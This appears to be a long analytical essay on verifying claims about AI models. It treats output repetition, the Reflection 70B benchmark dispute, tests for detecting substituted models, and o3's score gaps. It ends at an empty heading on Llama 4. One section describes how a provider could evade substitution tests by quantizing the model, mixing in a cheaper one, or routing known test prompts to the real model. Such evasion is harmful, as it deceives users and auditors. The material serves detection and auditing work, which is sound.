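On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a short story on X from what he called "a new model that is good at creative writing". He included the prompt, a one-sentence request for a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief. The story is 1,172 words long, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Its narrator is a chatbot. A woman called Mila talks to it for a month about losing her partner, Kai.

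Altman wrote that he was "not sure yet how/when it will get released", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI takes aim at authors with a new AI model*. He didn't name the model or say how many stories it had produced, whether anyone had edited this one, or whether the model had received other instructions. Readers were in much the same position as buyers of Racter's book, except that Chamberlain had claimed the text was unedited.

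The story cannot supply the missing details. Neowin's *Sam Altman shows off outputs from in-development model that sounds more human* reproduces the opening, in which the narrator lists the instructions it has supposedly received, ending with "above all, be original". The prompt that Altman posted does not ask for originality. The model probably invented the line for its fictional narrator, but the story would look the same if OpenAI had given the model a further instruction that Altman left out.

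Altman may have posted the first story he got, but there was still some selection. He wrote that this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him, so he must have read a good deal of AI writing that hadn't. He would also hardly have announced the new model with a dull story.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever released the model. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes GPT-5, released in August 2025, as clearly better at creative writing than OpenAI's earlier models, so OpenAI may have trained it with the same methods as this model. But Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that in January 2026 Altman admitted the company had "screwed that up" with the writing of GPT-5.2, and hoped later versions would be much better at writing than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 less than two weeks before he posted the story. If the model behind the story had since been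 released, he would probably have compared later versions to that model instead. This is a guess from one remark, and parts of the model may still survive in later products.

When the story appeared, outsiders had the prompt but couldn't run it on the model. They couldn't estimate how often the model wrote that well, or find out how much of the story it would repeat if given the prompt again.

### Repetition in grammar

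Researchers who can run a model many times have measured how much it repeats itself. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated grammar using software that labels every word with its part of speech and finds the sequences of labels that recur most often across a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun, a preposition, an article, an adjective and a noun. Shaib and colleagues call such sequences "syntactic templates", but they contain no fixed words and are not texts that somebody wrote in advance.

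When eight language models summarised film reviews, 95 percent of their summaries contained at least one recurring sequence of six labels, compared with 38 percent of human-written texts. Changing the settings that make word choices more random hardly affected the result in the one model tested.

Part of the gap comes from length, because longer texts have more room for patterns. Per word, GPT-4o and OLMo-7B used almost exactly as many patterns as the human-written summaries (0.041 against 0.040), although Llama-3-70B used nearly four times as many. The gap also depends on the kind of text. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow strict conventions, 83 percent of the human-written texts contained a recurring pattern, compared with an average of 88 percent for the models.

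OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could search it for the source of the patterns the model overuses. They found about 75 percent of these patterns among the most common sequences in a large sample of the data, compared with 34 percent of randomly chosen sequences. The model had already learned the patterns by the first saved version they examined, early in training.

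Models can also repeat training text word for word, which bears on the TechTalks writer's remark that the *Guardian* had used GPT-3 "like an advanced search engine". Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo on passages that occur especially often in its training data. It continued 5.3 percent of them exactly, and 6.4 percent with at least the same sequence of parts of speech. In some of the inexact cases, it replaced a word with a synonym or changed the figures in a sentence. Recall was thus uncommon even for passages chosen because they were frequent. These results are for one small model and don't transfer directly to GPT-3.

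### Repetition in plots and ideas

Two stories can have different sentences and the same plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's policemen did this. In 50 continuations the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and 16 of the continuations mentioned a bakery.

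Of GPT-4's 100 continuations for the policeman, 50 have "second left" and 18 have "second right", which makes 1,378 matching pairs out of 4,950. Even if the other 32 had nothing in common, the formula that gave 10.4 templates for Racter's jokes would give only about 3.6 here, so the continuations are less varied than the jokes.

Xu and colleagues devised the Sui Generis score to measure this for whole stories. They cut a story into short segments. To score a segment, they stop the story at each point before it, have a model write 20 new continuations from there, and use GPT-4 to find the share of them, p, that contains a similar piece of plot. The score is an average of −log p that gives more weight to the earlier stopping points. A plot element that recurs in half of the continuations contributes about 0.7, and one that recurs in only one of the 20 contributes 3.0. An element that never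 recurs contributes 13.8, apparently because the software replaces zero with one in a million.

In a comparison using 100 stories, half from an online writing forum and half from summaries of television episodes, human plots scored well above those of GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, beating LLaMA-3's by more than 6 points. Using GPT-4 to write the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories raised their scores by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the two models, from different companies, tend to write the same plots.

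Xu and colleagues also tried to beat their own measure by selection. They built one story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates for each piece and keeping the highest-scoring one. The story reached the human level when they scored it with 20 continuations, but with 100 its score fell to 3.8, which was 6.4 points below a human story on the same prompt. The selected story contained plot elements rare enough to be missing from the smaller sample. An element that turns up in 2 percent of continuations will be missing from all 20 of them 67 percent of the time, but from all 100 only 13 percent of the time. The test covered only one story, but it suggests that people who suspect selection should take a larger sample before they trust a measure of originality.

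The score favours people because language models write all the continuations, so it measures how often models, rather than other people, would come up with a human plot. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), Thennal D K and Hatzel made a fairer comparison by collecting several human stories for each of 44 prompts. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, software compared a reference story with two others on the same prompt and chose the one with the more similar plot. Its choice matched the human judges' 82 percent of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another.

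When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the software chose it 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were by people, it chose the human candidate only 30.8 percent of the time. A story by a person therefore tended to be closer to a model's story than to another person's. Similarly, the centre of a scattered group of points is usually nearer to any given point than a second point is. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models converge on a typical story.

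They still compared a single model with many authors, and one person who wrote two stories on the same prompt might also repeat himself. But this can't explain the whole difference, since stories by different models also resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories.

The best-known claim about similarity between models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

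In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a baseline, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all same-request pairs were above 0.8. That share is still two to three times as high, but the excess is much smaller than the original baseline suggests.

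Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the most striking example in the paper by Jiang and colleagues, who had reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, produced two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90 percent contained a river and only 3 percent involved weaving. The rest were a wide range of ideas that each appeared rarely. The correction does not make the models look more inventive.

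Neither team measured how people answer the same requests. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be copying a human habit rather than narrowing it. Schaeffer and colleagues did run a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use the results as a baseline.

### Whether repetition points to templates

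Lining up the repeats in Racter's output was enough to recover many of its templates. Some of the evidence in the new measurements also resembles the output of templates. When OLMo reproduces a familiar sentence with new figures in it, a template with a slot for the figures would print the same thing.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) covers 44,782 stories from 20 models, which also repeatedly use a few names. Controlling the choice of names removed up to 95 percent of this concentration, but stories written without a particular starting idea still had similar plots. Changing a character's name in a template would likewise leave the plot much the same. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models repeatedly used one three-part plot, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

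The formula for counting templates actually measures variety, and it gives the same answer for the same text whatever produced it. It would give a low number for people finishing the phrase "as busy as a", an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, though nobody supposes that those people are filling slots. GPT-4's score of 3.6 means only that its directions to the station repeat as often as they would if it chose equally among three or four versions.

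The way a program repeats itself is better evidence of how it works. Racter printed the same 64 words in a row in three different conversations, and the surrounding differences fell in the same few places. The policemen in GPT-4's texts give the same direction in different sentences, one mentioning a library and another a square to cross. A programmer could imitate this variation with enough templates, but would have to write a set for every opening a user might supply.

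Different language models sometimes produce identical phrases. Jiang and colleagues found that two models from the Chinese company Alibaba had produced the same nine-word motto for a page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement. Probably both models learned from many advertisements, or one learned from text another model had generated. A shared template is less likely because both companies would need copies of the same file. Jiang and colleagues mention overlapping data and contamination by model-generated text as possible causes but could not establish either.

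A model whose favourite names are banned overuses other names instead. A program that picked evenly from a list would spread its choices over the remaining names, so the result counts against an even list. But a template program with a weighted list would also overuse other names, so the test doesn't distinguish it from a model.

Changing the request is a better test. ELIZA responds to a change in wording only if its script has a rule for it. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, then added to the request that the writer was a poet known for startling imagery. The models followed this instruction without anyone having to write a template for poets on each topic, such as silence or the Internet. Their answers became more varied by most of the study's measures, and among the answers the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea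 fell from 48 to about 35 percent. Yet the effective number of ideas was still small, rising only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

The word "template" no longer separates Racter from other writers if it covers any regularity a writer falls back on. In that looser sense, it includes the three-part hero plot, which a model could be said to have learned during training, and the regularities in the human-written medical reviews. In the narrower sense, the general mechanism of a language model isn't in dispute. People knew before they read the *Guardian* that GPT-3 calculates probabilities for the next piece of text.

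Repetition matters more for deciding how much credit a published text deserves. A reader who sees one continuation of Kafka's story may think the bakery is a good detail, and only someone who has seen many will recognise it as a habit. A small sample is enough to find the strongest habits. If an element appears in half of a model's outputs, there is about a 96 percent chance that it will appear at least twice in eight drafts, so the *Guardian*'s eight drafts would have been enough to reveal GPT-3's strongest habits. For the 2025 story, OpenAI could have run Altman's prompt another hundred times and published the results, so that readers could check how often Mila and Kai reappeared.

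## Reflection 70B: finding out which model answers

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, announced a language model called Reflection 70B, which he described as "the world's top open-source model". Unlike the model behind Altman's story, this one could be downloaded, so anyone with enough computing power could test it against Shumer's claims. People who did so could not reproduce his results. Shumer said that a better version was running on a private server, and some people who tried that version suspected that it was another company's model.

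### The scores and the download

Shumer had further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, on artificial examples made with tools from another startup, Glaive AI. The training was supposed to make the model check its answer for mistakes before finishing. In an example shown by The Decoder, the model first names Venus as the planet closest to the Sun, then corrects this to Mercury. OthersideAI had also run software to check the training data for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions or answers.

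The announced scores were very high for a model of this size. VentureBeat (2024) published them as Shumer gave them because it could not run such tests itself and most developers had been honest with it.

Within days, people who ran the downloaded weights were getting much lower scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Reflection on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to VentureBeat, it scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had set out to improve. Shumer replied that the files had been damaged during upload to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that his "internal API" did not have the problem. He promised corrected weights but had not delivered them by 10 September, when he apologised for getting ahead of himself. The same day Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, admitted that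 he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. Shumer had invested in Glaive but didn't mention this at the launch.

About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published an explanation along with weights, training data and code. He had found a bug in the scoring program, which mishandled responses from an outside API and so inflated some results, mainly on the two mathematics tests. VentureBeat printed both sets of scores:

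| Test | Announced | Chaudhary's re-run | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

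The bug explains the two largest drops, but not the low MMLU score that Artificial Analysis had found, because Chaudhary's re-run came out slightly above the announced figure on that test. There must have been at least two separate problems, one in the scoring and one in the first set of files. Chaudhary's re-run was also a developer's own measurement. *Adding Evaluation Results* records an outside result for the new files, 59.35 percent on MMLU-Pro, but that was not one of the announced tests. By 5 October Shumer had acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024).

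### Was the hosted version Claude?

Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had spent days trying to host the model, publicly asked Shumer why his private API performed so much better than the download. Other people noticed that some of the API's answers seemed to refer to Claude, Anthropic's model, and concluded that the API was passing requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and returning the replies. One user of X accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community".

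The argument also continued on the model's Hugging Face page. In one thread, gileneo's *🚩 Report*, a commenter wrote that anyone could run the model and that nobody could reproduce the evidence against it. Another replied that the evidence came from Shumer's private server, which they called "just a proxy for sonnet 3.5". They were arguing about different things, because the first meant the model's files and the second meant the server.

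Part of the evidence in that thread concerned tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so if a user tells a service to stop after ten tokens, where the answer breaks off depends on the model's token list. A model built on Llama should break off where Llama does. Training it on Claude's writing could teach it Claude's phrases, or even Claude's name, but ordinary training doesn't change the token list. A careful record of where the answers stopped would therefore have been much better evidence than anything the model wrote about itself. But to check such a record, somebody else would have needed access to the same server in the same state.

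Chaudhary denied that the service had used Claude or filtered any words. He said it had run on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to the code or the servers. He also said some of the strange behaviour was reproducible, which fits a model that had picked up Claude's name from its training data. A Reddit user objected that Chaudhary had had a month to train a model to behave that way. Another searched the published training data and found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times, a sign that much of the data might have come from ChatGPT.

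Outsiders established that the first download fell far short of the announced scores, and the developers eventually withdrew several of those scores. The claim that the server forwarded requests to Claude in September remains an allegation. Server logs or Anthropic's billing records could settle it, but the files published in October can't, because they only show what a model did that month.

### Names and turns of phrase

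The easiest way to identify a hidden model is to ask for its name. Will Cai, Tianneng Shi and two colleagues at Berkeley tested this method in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), putting identity questions to several models 500 times each. The models could often give their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but they answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction can also easily defeat the test. When the team used one to tell other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, most answers followed it, though one model occasionally answered that it came from Mistral AI and not Meta.

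A model's style is harder to disguise. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five models and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Characteristic words and phrases included "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to the text" and "based on" for Claude. Most of the difference was in word choice, since accuracy was still 88.9 percent after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. It was 91.8 percent after another model translated the answers into Chinese.

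Such a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8 percent of them as ChatGPT's. Some judges made the same mistake when they took ELIZA for a person because it didn't resemble the chatbots they knew. Closely related models are also harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8 percent for four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would give 25 percent.

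Style also spreads through training data. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where chance is 50 percent. If Glaive's examples came partly from Claude, Reflection would have sounded like Claude even if nobody was forwarding prompts to Claude.

### A distance between two samples

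A person who has a trustworthy copy of the advertised model can ask a narrower question, which is whether the service's answers look like random draws from that copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a statistical test. They send the same prompts to the reference copy and to the service, many times each, and compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

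MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, k is a score for how similar two answers are, and E means the average over all such pairs. If both sources behave identically, all three averages are the same and the result is zero. If answers resemble those from their own source more than those from the other, the result is positive.

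Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose a prompt asks for directions in two words. The reference model answers "second left" 75 percent of the time and "second right" 25 percent. The service answers "second left" half the time and "first left" the other half.

- Two reference answers agree in both words with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and otherwise in one word, so E k(x, x′) = 1.625.
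- Two answers from the service agree in both words half the time and in one word the other half, so E k(y, y′) = 1.5.
- One answer from each source gives E k(x, y) = 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25.

MMD² is then 1.625 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.625.

This choice of k compares the sources one position at a time, so it misses differences that are only in how words are combined. If one source alternates between "second left" and "first right", and the other between "second right" and "first left", the distance is zero although they never give the same directions. Gao and colleagues accept this because the measure needs few samples, and because in practice most changes to a model also shift the frequencies of individual words.

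Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester has to know how large a distance could arise by chance. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and compute the distance again. The tester repeats this a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, it counts as a difference at the usual 5 percent level.

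With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically detected that share of real changes. The changes included watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money. When Gao and colleagues substituted an entirely different model, the test detected it every time, except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent.

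They then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. At the 1 percent significance level they used, chance alone would account for less than one. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Four companies passed every test, including Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded, a connection the paper discloses. Quantization, a watermark or a bug in the sampling code would also cause a failure, so failing doesn't mean that a company had swapped the model.

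### How a provider can escape detection

Cai and colleagues studied how someone could cheat these tests. The easiest way is to quantize the model, which changes the output so little that their text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling the two versions apart. Ordinary benchmarks were hardly more useful. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 percent in a quantized version.

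A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the MMD test did no better than chance when 20 percent of the answers came from a quantized model. Mixing hides the substitution so well because MMD² shrinks to s² times its full value when a share s of the answers comes from the substitute. In the example with the directions, a share of 20 percent would cut MMD² from 0.625 to 0.025, and the tester would need roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

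A more careful provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Honest providers may also be wrongly suspected. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to their own copies of models and to several commercial services, always choosing the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

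### Resold models in 2026

In many countries people can't buy access to OpenAI's or Google's models directly, so some use resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested three of the services on eight models each. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed an identity test that compares a model's answers to prepared questions with those of known models. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the test wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time.

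Some of the failures look like cheating. What one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and it is hard to see how a reseller would profit from that. What two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4, a Chinese model with nine billion parameters, but only loosely, and the real model may have been missing from the library.

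All three resellers passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8 percent on Google's own service to about 37 percent on theirs. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. If the identity test was right, the resellers were serving the correct model, but something, perhaps a hidden instruction or a limit on its output, made its answers less accurate. A researcher who had checked only the model's identity would still have published false results about it.

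*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest and cheapest test, in which the tester asks a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to pick different options. Suppose the reference copy picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries, and the reseller's version picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times, according to a standard chi-squared test. The full test combines five such questions, each asked 50 times. For the four models the paper examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, and the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

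They can also estimate which model has been substituted and for what share of requests, if they have already recorded the candidate models' usual answers from trusted sources. Their simulations assume that the reseller mixes models at a constant rate. A reseller that recognised the five questions could use the advertised model to answer them and substitute another for all other requests. For some models, a changed setting or hidden instruction is enough to make the correct model fail the test.

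### What the probabilities gave away

Some services return the model's scores or probabilities along with the text, which provide much more information than the text alone. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Anyone with the same weights can compute these numbers and compare them with the service's. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods, though the numbers vary a little between machines.

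Outsiders can learn something about a model from its scores even without a copy of it. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's width, is typically several thousand, while the vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't vary independently of one another.

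Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four. If its internal numbers are a and b, its fixed table might produce the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt might give 3, 1, 4, 5 and another 1, 4, 5, −2. After enough prompts, an outsider who doesn't know the table can still find that two of the scores always determine the other two, so the width must be two. For a real model, the outsider stacks thousands of lists of scores into a matrix and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to count the independent directions they contain.

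Companies didn't return the full lists, but some let users add a bonus to the score of any chosen token. A user could raise one token after another into the short list of top results, subtract the known bonus, and so recover the rest. Cai and colleagues credit two teams, one including Nicholas Carlini and the other Matthew Finlayson, with showing in 2024 that such methods worked. Several large providers then removed or restricted the feature. By March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for at most 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

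Width is only a clue to a model's total size, which also depends on the number of layers. In a standard design, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer. The directions are more useful for identification because they depend on the fixed table and so serve as a signature of the model. But Cai and colleagues call the method impractical now that no well-known provider gives out the full scores.

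### Proving which weights ran

All these tests infer the model from its behaviour. Hardware attestation instead lets the provider prove which program and weights are running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter while it runs.

When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the code. The chip signs the hash with its own key, so the user can check that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the published program. That program then computes the hash of the model's weights. It also holds the key for the encrypted connection to the user, so the provider can't replace the answer on the way.

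If Glaive had run Reflection this way, anyone could have compared the server's hash with that of the files on Hugging Face and seen any difference on the first day. Users could also have read any code that forwarded requests to Anthropic.

Cai and colleagues tested attestation with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. It slowed output by about 15 percent for a single request but only 3 percent for 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial services run. The slowdown is therefore not the main obstacle. Providers have to be willing to use attestation, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

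Attestation proves less when a model's weights are secret. Users can check that the model's name always refers to the same hash, which confirms that the company hasn't quietly changed the model, but they can't see how it was made or what it was built from.

### An undisclosed base model

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2, and was much cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Users soon noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s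 Kimi Tech* (2026).

As with Reflection, users became suspicious when they found another model's name, but here the company confirmed the connection within days. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor later published its training method in a paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

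A test of equality would have been little help. Gao and colleagues could usually detect further training after a single pass through 1,000 examples, and Cursor had done vastly more training than that. Gao's test would almost certainly have shown, correctly, that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 were different models, but not where Composer 2 came from. Cursor had left out part of the model's provenance, though this did not make its scores false.

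### Racter without a reference copy

Nearly all these methods compare an unknown system with a known one. Gao and colleagues had Meta's weights, Zhang and colleagues had the official services, and Sun and colleagues had thousands of labelled answers. Inferring a model's width doesn't require a known copy, but it does require the model's scores for possible next words, which a printed book doesn't contain.

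Racter's critics had the home version, which can't serve as a reference copy of the original program, though it looks like one. A statistical test would easily distinguish its conversations from the poems and stories in *The Policeman's Beard*, but nobody disputes that the two differ. The test wouldn't show whether the difference came from a better engine, richer files or Chamberlain's own writing. It would also treat the book as a random sample of the original program's output, when Chamberlain had chosen what to print.

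Somebody could also train a classifier on Chamberlain's own published fiction to see whether Racter's prose resembles his. A match would prove little, because the classifier of Sun and colleagues still recognised most answers when their words were in random order. A program that built every sentence from single words could therefore pass for Chamberlain if he had chosen the words.

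## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: when the tested version is not the released one

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced test scores for o3, a language model that reasons at length in text before it answers. The model it released under the same name on 16 April 2025 did much worse on two well-known tests, and was not the one that had produced the December scores. The earlier model certainly existed, because an outside organisation had tested it in December, whereas outsiders had doubted whether the model behind Reflection's announced scores existed.

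### The two o3s on ARC-AGI

The organisation was the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. In each puzzle of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize tests commercial models on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers.

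At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize let o3 make six attempts at each puzzle in one run and 1,024 in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7 and 87.5 percent, respectively. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent.

Extra attempts help because software can compare them. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes reasoning systems that take a vote among many attempts, and o3 probably worked this way too. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 40 percent of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 10 percent. One attempt will probably fail, but the most common of 1,024 answers will almost certainly be right. If the model makes the same mistake in 45 percent of its attempts, that mistake will win the vote about 96 percent of the time. Nobody has to recognise the right answer, whereas the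 *Guardian*'s editors had to recognise a good paragraph. The vote is therefore a fair part of the system, provided that users get it too.

ARC Prize later tested the released o3 at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a question.

| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private |
|---|---|---:|
| December 2024 | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% |
| December 2024 | 6 attempts | 75.7% |
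| Released in April 2025 | high effort | 60.8% |
| Released in April 2025 | medium effort | 53% |
| Released in April 2025 | low effort | 41% |

The high-effort score came about two months after the others. In April most of the high-effort runs timed out, and ARC Prize received answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It linked the timeouts to its own software, which could only request answers in a mode that did not suit long reasoning. o3 got 82 percent of the 37 right, but answers to easy puzzles tended to come back first, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) warns readers not to rely on that result. Counting every missing answer as wrong, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does, would have given about 30 percent. The eventual score was roughly midway between the two figures, more than 20 points from each.

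OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the December and April versions of o3 were different models. The released model could take images as well as text, had less computing power for each question, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the December model on ARC-AGI puzzles, and said it had not directly trained the released one on them. Racter's makers left no such list of differences for the home version.

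The April post says that training covered 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which sounds as if it included test puzzles. The December report specifies 75 percent of the public training set, which ARC Prize publishes to prepare solvers for the test. Practice on those puzzles may still have raised the score. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the practice when it reported the December results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 15-point difference between 75.7 and 60.8 percent came from the practice, the computing budget or the model itself.

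Cost doesn't settle the question either. ARC Prize has priced the same tokens from the six-attempt run at about $200 a puzzle using one OpenAI model's rates and $26 using another's. The released o3 cost $0.50 a puzzle at high effort.

A publicly released model later matched the December scores, though it was not o3. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that Alibaba released in August 2026, at exactly 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

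### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2 percent of them. In the December livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could get over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing for each question. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own results for the released model, which scored about 10 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

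The test itself had changed. OpenAI's figure was for 180 problems, and Epoch's was for 290 in a later version of the collection. Chance can't explain the drop, since a gap of 15 points is about four standard errors for sets of those sizes. The new problems probably can't explain all of it either. If o3 solved 45 of the original 180 and all of those were still in the larger set, it would have scored 15.5 percent even if it had failed every added problem.

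The remaining possible explanations are the computing budget and the model. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and everyday use, so its results might differ from the demonstration, according to Candid.Technology. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch later found. Chen had also mentioned the aggressive settings. The announcement was therefore accurate about the December system, but a listener could not have known that the o3 on sale in April would score less than half as high.

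A separate row broke out in January 2025 over who had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

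None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. A model that had memorised 250 of them should have scored far above 25 percent. But a developer can benefit from a test in other ways, for instance by choosing the version of its model that scores best on it, and readers couldn't tell that from the score alone.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

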